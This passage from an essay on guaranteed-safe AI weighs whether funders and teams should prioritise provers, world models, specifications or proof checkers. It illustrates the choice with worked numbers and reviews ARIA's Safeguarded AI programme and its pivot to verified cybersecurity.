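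The case for working on provers first is that proving took most of the labour on seL4 and few people can do it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Progress is also easy to measure, because every attempted proof can be checked. The danger is duplicating what the large AI companies will do anyway. Ammann explains that ARIA had planned to fund specialised AI for proving but moved the money into tools because general models improved faster than expected. The best remaining reason to work on provers is that their record is weakest in finding certificates for continuous systems.

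One reason to work on world models first is that engineers describe different parts of a system in different formal languages. A power grid, for example, combines switches, continuous currents, random demand and perhaps neural networks. Ammann wants a common foundation for describing all of them, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which modern databases are built.

The choice of language can decide whether a guarantee is useful. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. A program that tracks only ranges computes a range of −1 to 1 for the answer, although it is always 0. Similarly, a grid model that didn't record that one line feeds another would include overloads that can't happen.

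The risk is spending years on a general language that nobody uses. Writing a narrow model alongside it guards against this, provided somebody needs the model.

One reason to start with specification and review is that people take a long time to agree on rules, and they can begin without a prover. Another is that, in the supply-chain interviews, professionals who couldn't follow an AI's reasoning often repeated the analysis by hand, even if the AI was rarely wrong. A verified recommendation might save them no time unless they can see what the proof covers. This order wastes effort when people debate rules about things the model will never represent, so each rule should come with a concrete case it would decide.

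Checkers and hardware could come first because one checker can serve every application, one bug in it can invalidate every proof, and hardware takes years to replace. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in a pattern that changes bits in neighbouring rows. Even a correct checker could give a wrong answer on such memory. But if the world model leaves a 9.5% chance of harm, cutting the chance of a checker error from one in a million to one in a billion would make no practical difference. This order makes most sense when a hostile AI writes the proofs and the world model is already good.

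### Preparing now and proving later

Another strategy is to rely on general AI progress for most of the proving and formalisation. Goldhaber and Omohundro recommend preparing for future tools rather than building large systems with current ones. In 2024 they wrote that a team might spend a year building safe software for an industrial process, and that two years later an AI might produce a verified version in an afternoon. A team that agrees would write the specification and world model now, list the theorems it needs proved, and try each new AI model on them.

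Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much provers improve. For example, the battery controller needs 80 weeks of proving and 20 weeks of other work. Suppose a better prover becomes available in a year.

| Plan | Weeks to finish if proving becomes 10 times faster | If it becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never change prover | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing for a year, then start | 80 | 112 |
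| Write the model and specification now, prove later | 60 | 92 |
| Start now, including proofs, and switch when the better prover arrives | 57 | 76 |

With a tenfold improvement, preparing and then waiting finishes only three weeks later than starting the proofs at once, for about half the labour. With a twofold improvement, it finishes 16 weeks later. Starting the proofs early can also expose mistakes in the specification, a benefit the table doesn't include. Waiting without preparing is never the best plan here.

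The forecast about provers has held up fairly well, at least for lemmas and short functions that people had already specified. Goldhaber and Omohundro also imagined that in 2025 an openly available model would start replacing flawed code and rapidly eliminate the world's software vulnerabilities, which hasn't happened. Faster proving hasn't removed the work of deciding what to prove, so a team following this strategy should do that work while it waits.

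### Building one thin example first

The opposite strategy is to connect crude versions of all the components as soon as possible. A team would choose one action and one safety rule, then run the whole chain from proposal to release on real equipment. It would then invite people to break the chain and record which component caused each failure. Goldhaber and Omohundro also propose small demonstrations, such as a provably secure camera system, which governments could copy after an AI-caused disaster. Tegmark reports that his team is applying AI-written verified code to the messaging app Signal.

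HACMS worked much like this. The researchers had to deliver a working vehicle to the Red Team at the end of every phase, so they couldn't put off integration. The strategy's weakness is that people tend to choose an example they expect to work. Verifying a messaging app, for example, would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital's drug supply.

Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration more insistently than anyone. In early 2025 he called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and wrote that he didn't find papers full of details compelling. He had already made a bet. One of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, and Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or in the hands of a lock-picker. Goldhaber took the other side, with $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's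 $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a design with a formal proof against mechanical picking, and at least three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, with the design public in advance. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that resist picking.
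- If no credible attempt takes place, or nobody can tell whether production happened, each man gives half his stake to charity.

Goldhaber later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He breaks even at about 9% at these stakes, so the bet no longer looked attractive for him, but he didn't concede. The first deadline is less than three months away.

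If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody built a lock, we will learn more about people's priorities than about whether one is feasible. But the discussion of the terms was already informative, because commenters immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether it includes a motorised key that probes the lock to find the right shape. Trying all thousand keys at ten seconds each takes less than three hours, so the specification may also need a time limit. Omohundro replied by proposing to separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker can't learn anything about the correct key by probing the lock. That would make the proof easier, but somebody would still have to define the attacker and model the metal.

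Another commenter answered the "vaporware" charge by arguing that the field was too young to judge. They said the position paper was less than a year old, nobody had promised major projects for 2024, and several researchers were deliberately doing conceptual work until AI tools improved. That reply was fair in early 2025 but is much weaker in October 2026, especially for physical systems, where ARIA has cancelled the planned second round of applications to concentrate on cybersecurity. HACMS counters the charge for software, but nothing comparable does so for a power grid or a supply chain.

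### Threat modelling as an alternative

Hatfield-Dodds's alternative is *threat modelling*, which means directly listing what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as part of a broader set of methods, but he declined an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He thinks safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it, and that researchers should extend current testing and engineering with whatever works.

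For the battery region, a team could spend a week asking how people might lose power, what already prevents it and how anyone would notice. Someone from the hospital would probably mention that it loses power at a shortfall of 8. That remark would correct the specification with less effort than any tool, and nobody would need to learn a formal language.

A list covers combinations of faults less well. Suppose the team identifies ten faults that are harmless on their own, such as a late import or a stuck meter. They form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and few people would examine all of those carefully. A proof can cover every combination if the model includes all ten faults, but neither method covers a fault that nobody thought of.

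Threat modelling is a good first step towards a formal guarantee. HACMS, for example, began by stating what attackers could know and access. When a formal model would be unsound or vacuous, threat modelling is the better alternative. For a general-purpose assistant, a month of threat modelling will almost certainly reduce risk more than a month of trying to define harm in logic.

### A short decision procedure

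1. Choose one type of action and spend a few days on threat modelling with the people it could hurt.
2. Ask whether anyone can state the safety rule and bound the behaviour it depends on. If not, narrow the task or use other safety methods.
3. Build a crude version of every component and run it on past data, without letting it control anything.
4. Improve each component as far as you can in a week. A specialist might write one proof by hand, for example, or a second team might rewrite the specification.
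5. Work on the component whose improvement removed the most risk. If two are close, choose the world model, specification or checker over proof search, because a failed search only costs useful actions.
6. If AI companies are likely to supply a component soon, prepare test cases for it and spend the labour elsewhere.
7. Repeat the comparison whenever a much better AI model arrives or the system changes.

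The team should then change its order of work if it observes any of the following:

- **A general AI model beats the team's own prover.** The people training the prover should move to the world model or specification.
- **A more accurate world model leaves the guarantee as loose as before.** The limit is probably proof search, or a rule that is stricter than anyone needs.
- **Users keep redoing the verified analysis by hand.** Review tools should come before further proofs.
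- **Attackers get in beside the verified part.** Isolating the unverified code will usually help more than proving another property of the code that held.
- **A false proof passes the checker.** The gatekeeper should stop releasing actions until somebody has fixed the fault and rechecked the old proofs.
- **The demonstration runs for months without trouble.** The example may be too easy, and the team should try one with a less predictable environment.
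- **The theorems prepared for future AI remain unproved after several new models.** The team should hire a specialist, or simplify the design until current tools can handle it.

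## Where the money should go

The value of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A funder who has found the bottleneck may therefore still not know what to pay for, because someone else may be about to remove it anyway, whereas a team that has found its bottleneck usually knows what to work on next.

### When the larger constraint is the worse grant

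Suppose a country has 100 grid regions, none of which has a verified battery controller. Sixty lack only a prover that can handle the controller, 20 lack only an audited world model, and 20 lack both. Proof search is an obstacle in 80 regions and world modelling in 40, so proof search is the larger constraint.

A funder has £10m, enough to build either the prover or the models in two years. AI companies are already working on provers and will release a good enough one in two and a half years. Nobody else is paying for the models, which will take ten years without the grant.

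If the funder pays for the prover, 60 regions get their controllers six months early, a gain of 30 region-years. If it pays for the models, the 20 regions that lack only a model get their controllers eight years early. The 20 that lack both get theirs seven and a half years early, because they still have to wait for the companies' prover. The total gain is 310 region-years, about ten times the gain from paying for the prover.

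The result depends heavily on the forecast about the companies. Here is the same calculation if their prover also takes ten years:

| Grant | Region-years gained if the companies take 2.5 years | If they take 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | 30 | 480 |
| World models | 310 | 160 |

On these numbers, the funder should pay for the models if it is more than about 53% sure that the companies will deliver in two and a half years. Otherwise it should pay for the prover.

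A grant also helps only if more money would speed up the work. If a good model needs ten years of storm records, £10m won't produce it in two. But a modelling grant can be worthwhile even if the project will probably fail. If the companies deliver early, a modelling project with a one-in-five chance of success still gains 62 region-years on average, twice as many as a prover that is certain to work.

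ARIA applies a similar test to its own programmes. According to Ammann, each should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the best-documented case of a funder changing its mind about which work meets such a test.

### ARIA's first plan

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published ARIA's original thesis in February 2024 and later revised it. He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different sceptic.

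| Area | What the sceptic says | What ARIA wanted to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker |
| TA2, Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification isn't economically competitive | A controller, at least in simulation, that has verified safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones |
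| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that relies on one in production |

The thesis doesn't divide the £59m between these areas, but ARIA's later calls for proposals give some of the amounts. In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m for the software in TA1, which is the platform that stores and checks proofs and the interfaces for writing and reviewing them. By April, nine teams had funding for early work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In June, ARIA offered £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit that would do all the machine learning.

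"Machine learning" covered much more than proving. Dalrymple wanted AI that could help experts write world models and specifications, reason consistently about those models, produce safety guarantees, and train controllers that are easy to verify.

His larger aim was to show governments that this route could lead to safe superhuman AI in less than 15 years, and that meanwhile they could have more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that it would then be rational for rival states to agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with safety guarantees.

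### The cancelled £18m

ARIA asked applicants for the £18m to predict how far they would advance on their own measures of progress over two years, taking into account general improvements in AI. This is close to asking what the grant would change.

Dalrymple concluded that it would change too little. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive soon "by default", and that ARIA would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA stopped the selection and later moved the £18m into tooling.

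The terms of the call suggest other reasons why the grant might have achieved little. ARIA wanted a new kind of institution as well as research. It excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly, required at least £3.6m from other funders, and allowed applicants up to 40 pages for organisational questions but only 10 for technical ones. The TA1 teams were due to finish their platform in August or September 2027, and the programme ends that December, so the new organisation would have had only about four months with the finished platform.

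### From power grids to firewalls

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications, which would have covered physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Under the old timetable, it would have chosen two to four areas in July 2026 and expected working products or pilots by the end of 2027. The nine early teams, including SAILS, kept their existing funding, and ARIA said it might extend funding for a few of them.

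Dalrymple then became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her May 2026 thesis keeps the emphasis on proof but starts with cybersecurity. It also renumbers the areas, which makes ARIA's documents easy to misread.

| Label | In the 2024 thesis | In the 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Scaffolding | Tooling |
| TA2 | Machine learning, since cancelled | Applications |
| TA3 | Applications | No longer used |

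"ARIA cancelled TA2" and "ARIA is funding TA2" can therefore both be true.

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20m for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one independent "Red Team" at £2m to £3m to attack what they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, the Blue Team builds a component and proves it correct against a stated specification and threat model.
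2. For one week, the Red Team, which has been able to watch the whole process, tries to break it.
3. For one week, the Blue Team studies the results and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects backed by £22m, an average of £2.75m each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA also opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams on 4 September 2026. The current batch closes on 31 October, and applicants should hear back on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a few and may fund none. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists this call under the same £20m, so it isn't clear how much of the money is new.

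### What the decisions show about the bottleneck

ARIA's decisions are good evidence that one well-informed funder no longer thought dedicated prover development was the bottleneck. Dalrymple gave up the largest grant in his own plan, which is more persuasive than a forecast alone. Proving results since then, such as Aria's on Iris, mostly support his judgment for software.

But ARIA still pays for proof search. A funder can decide that nobody needs to fund a better prover and still spend heavily on running existing ones. ARIA expects Blue Teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, on average. Over six cycles (about 11 months), that could reach £1.2m, 40% of a £3m grant. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article by ARIA, tells teams to use whatever AI and tooling they can get.

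The evidence about world modelling is much weaker. The £18m would also have paid for AI that helps experts write world models, so Dalrymple was betting that this ability would also arrive without ARIA's funding. He may be right, but this bet is riskier than the one on proving because no checker can grade an AI's world models during training.

The move to cybersecurity also avoids the hardest modelling problems. ARIA limits its claims to attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, which it calls "pure cyber", and argues that such attacks have a bounded surface that people can in principle describe completely. No one would claim the same of a hospital's patients or a chatbot's readers. Even in cybersecurity, models are sometimes missing. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that emerge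 when two implementations disagree.

The physical applications that ARIA gave up wouldn't have settled the question either. Dalrymple had looked for areas where scientists already broadly agree on how things work, detailed measurements are possible, and small initial differences don't overwhelm the prediction. Those are sensible criteria for a demonstration, but they exclude most of the cases that worry Dickson.

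ARIA also gave reasons that have little to do with the four components. Dalrymple expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and progress in information technology produces feedback faster than progress in physical infrastructure. AI was making cyberattacks easier. The original plan assumed that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Together, these reasons might have led a funder to move to cybersecurity even if proving and modelling had been equally hard.

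### Who pays for which component

ARIA's budget isn't divided by the four components, so assigning its spending to them takes some judgement. The table also includes the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, as an example of spending on other safety work.

| Money | Amount and date | What it pays for | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA theory | 22 projects, total unknown | Languages for world models, specifications and certificates | World modelling, in general terms |
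| ARIA platform and interfaces | £14.2m, offered in February 2025 | Storing and checking proofs; tools for writing and reviewing models and specifications | Checker and specification |
| ARIA machine learning | £18m, offered in June 2025 and later moved to tooling | Originally AI for modelling, proving and control | Several |
| ARIA early applications | Nine teams by April 2025, total unknown | Requirements and draft models for particular industries | World modelling and specification |
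| ARIA cybersecurity | £22m, 2026 | Verified software and hardware | Proof search, specification and checker |
| Alignment Project | More than £27m by February 2026 | Research on making AI act as people intend | None of the four |

On these figures, the least funded work seems to be writing audited world models of particular places and industries, such as one regional grid or one vaccine's supply chain. ARIA pays for general languages that people could use to write such models. But Dalrymple planned the early application projects as part-time efforts, and ARIA cancelled the phase in which a few of them would have become full products. Tamper-resistant hardware that ties a proof to a device has no separate budget in these figures either.

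I don't put much weight on this ranking, because one grant often serves several components and ARIA's figures are hard to reconcile. The £14.2m, £18m and £22m add up to £54.2m, which leaves only £4.8m of the £59m for 22 theory projects, nine early application teams and the social-science work. Yet the University of Oxford reports that one theory project received £682,000. Either the figures count some of the money twice or the programme has changed size.

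The table also covers only one British programme and one British-led fund. It leaves out DARPA (which paid for HACMS), philanthropic funds for AI and mathematics, the non-profits Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation, and investors in companies that build AI provers. Adding the investors and the mathematics funds would probably make proof search look even better funded. Atlas Computing has worked on tools for both specification and proof, so its budget would count towards both. A large DARPA programme on physical modelling could overturn the ranking.

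The funding gap in world modelling is for people who can convert ordinary models, which are built for prediction rather than soundness, into sound ones. Grid operators and drug companies already pay engineers to build the ordinary models. If that spending counted, world modelling might be the best-funded component.

### The case for spending on other safety work

Critics can accept all of this and still think the money should go elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds's argument for threat modelling also applies to grants. On 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the Alignment Project's first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. Even if the grants used the whole £27m, they averaged only about £450,000 each, so an average ARIA cybersecurity project costs as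 much as six alignment projects.

ARIA's change of plan gives the critics another argument. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI placed behind it. If companies keep releasing general-purpose models directly to the public, and governments don't agree to stop them, guarantees won't cover most of the danger. Money for evaluating those models or improving their behavior goes toward systems that people use.

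Alignment research would also help guaranteed-safe AI, because no checker can catch a deliberate omission from a specification. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's progress depends partly on how aligned and reliable AI systems are, and lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030 as one of its open questions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names ARIA among the Alignment Project's backers, so ARIA evidently sees some merit in funding both alignment research and guaranteed-safe AI.

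The best reply is that verified security components don't depend on AI companies' cooperation. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A water company could install one whatever the AI companies do, and it would work equally well against human attackers. Alignment research at one company doesn't stop an attacker who uses another company's model.

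ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It bases this on estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year and that 30–40% of this comes from purely technical attacks. The rest involves phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers, which a proof about the code wouldn't prevent. The trillion-pound figure overstates what a grant can achieve, because somebody would also have to replace a vast amount of existing software to get the full benefit. But if a £3m project prevented just one large attack on a power grid, it would probably pay for itself.

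The better grant depends on which danger the funder wants to reduce. For general-purpose assistants, I think the critics are right, because money spent on formal guarantees would mostly pay for attempts to define harm and to model readers. For infrastructure, verified components look like a good use of public money, although the next £3m will probably achieve less now that ARIA has committed £22m.

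### Where an extra pound would go furthest

Money should go to **narrow world models that an operator has agreed to use**. A grant could pay a grid operator's engineers and a few formal-methods specialists to turn an existing model of one region into a sound one and test it on records of storms and equipment failures. Such a grant is less likely to duplicate ARIA's work now that ARIA has withdrawn from physical applications. Without the operator's commitment, the money may produce a model that nobody maintains.

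Donors could fund **maintenance of ARIA's open-source tools after 2027**. Ammann reports that tooling is already fully funded, so another donor would add little there now. But ARIA cancelled the machine-learning organisation that was going to maintain the platform's code, and the 2026 thesis still lists long-term maintenance as an open question. A modest commitment now might keep several years of work from being wasted.

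**Hard test problems for AI companies.** Certificates for continuous physical systems are the main exception to the argument against paying for provers. Even here, a funder may not need to build a prover. Dalrymple says frontier AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on. A public collection of grid and robot control problems, each with a checker to grade the answers, would cost far less than £18m and could redirect much larger sums of the companies' spending.

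**Independent proof checkers.** Everyone who relies on a proof benefits from a second checker, so each user has a reason to let somebody else pay for it. The work is also small by the standards of AI research. ARIA lists the proof infrastructure as a possible target for its Blue Teams, so a funder should first find out whether one of them has taken it on.

Whatever it chooses to fund, a funder should pay in stages. Before offering the £18m, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, so it could still cancel the main award when its forecast changed. A funder could build a similar check into every grant by trying the newest general AI model on the grantee's test problems every six months and ending payment for any part of the work the model can already do.
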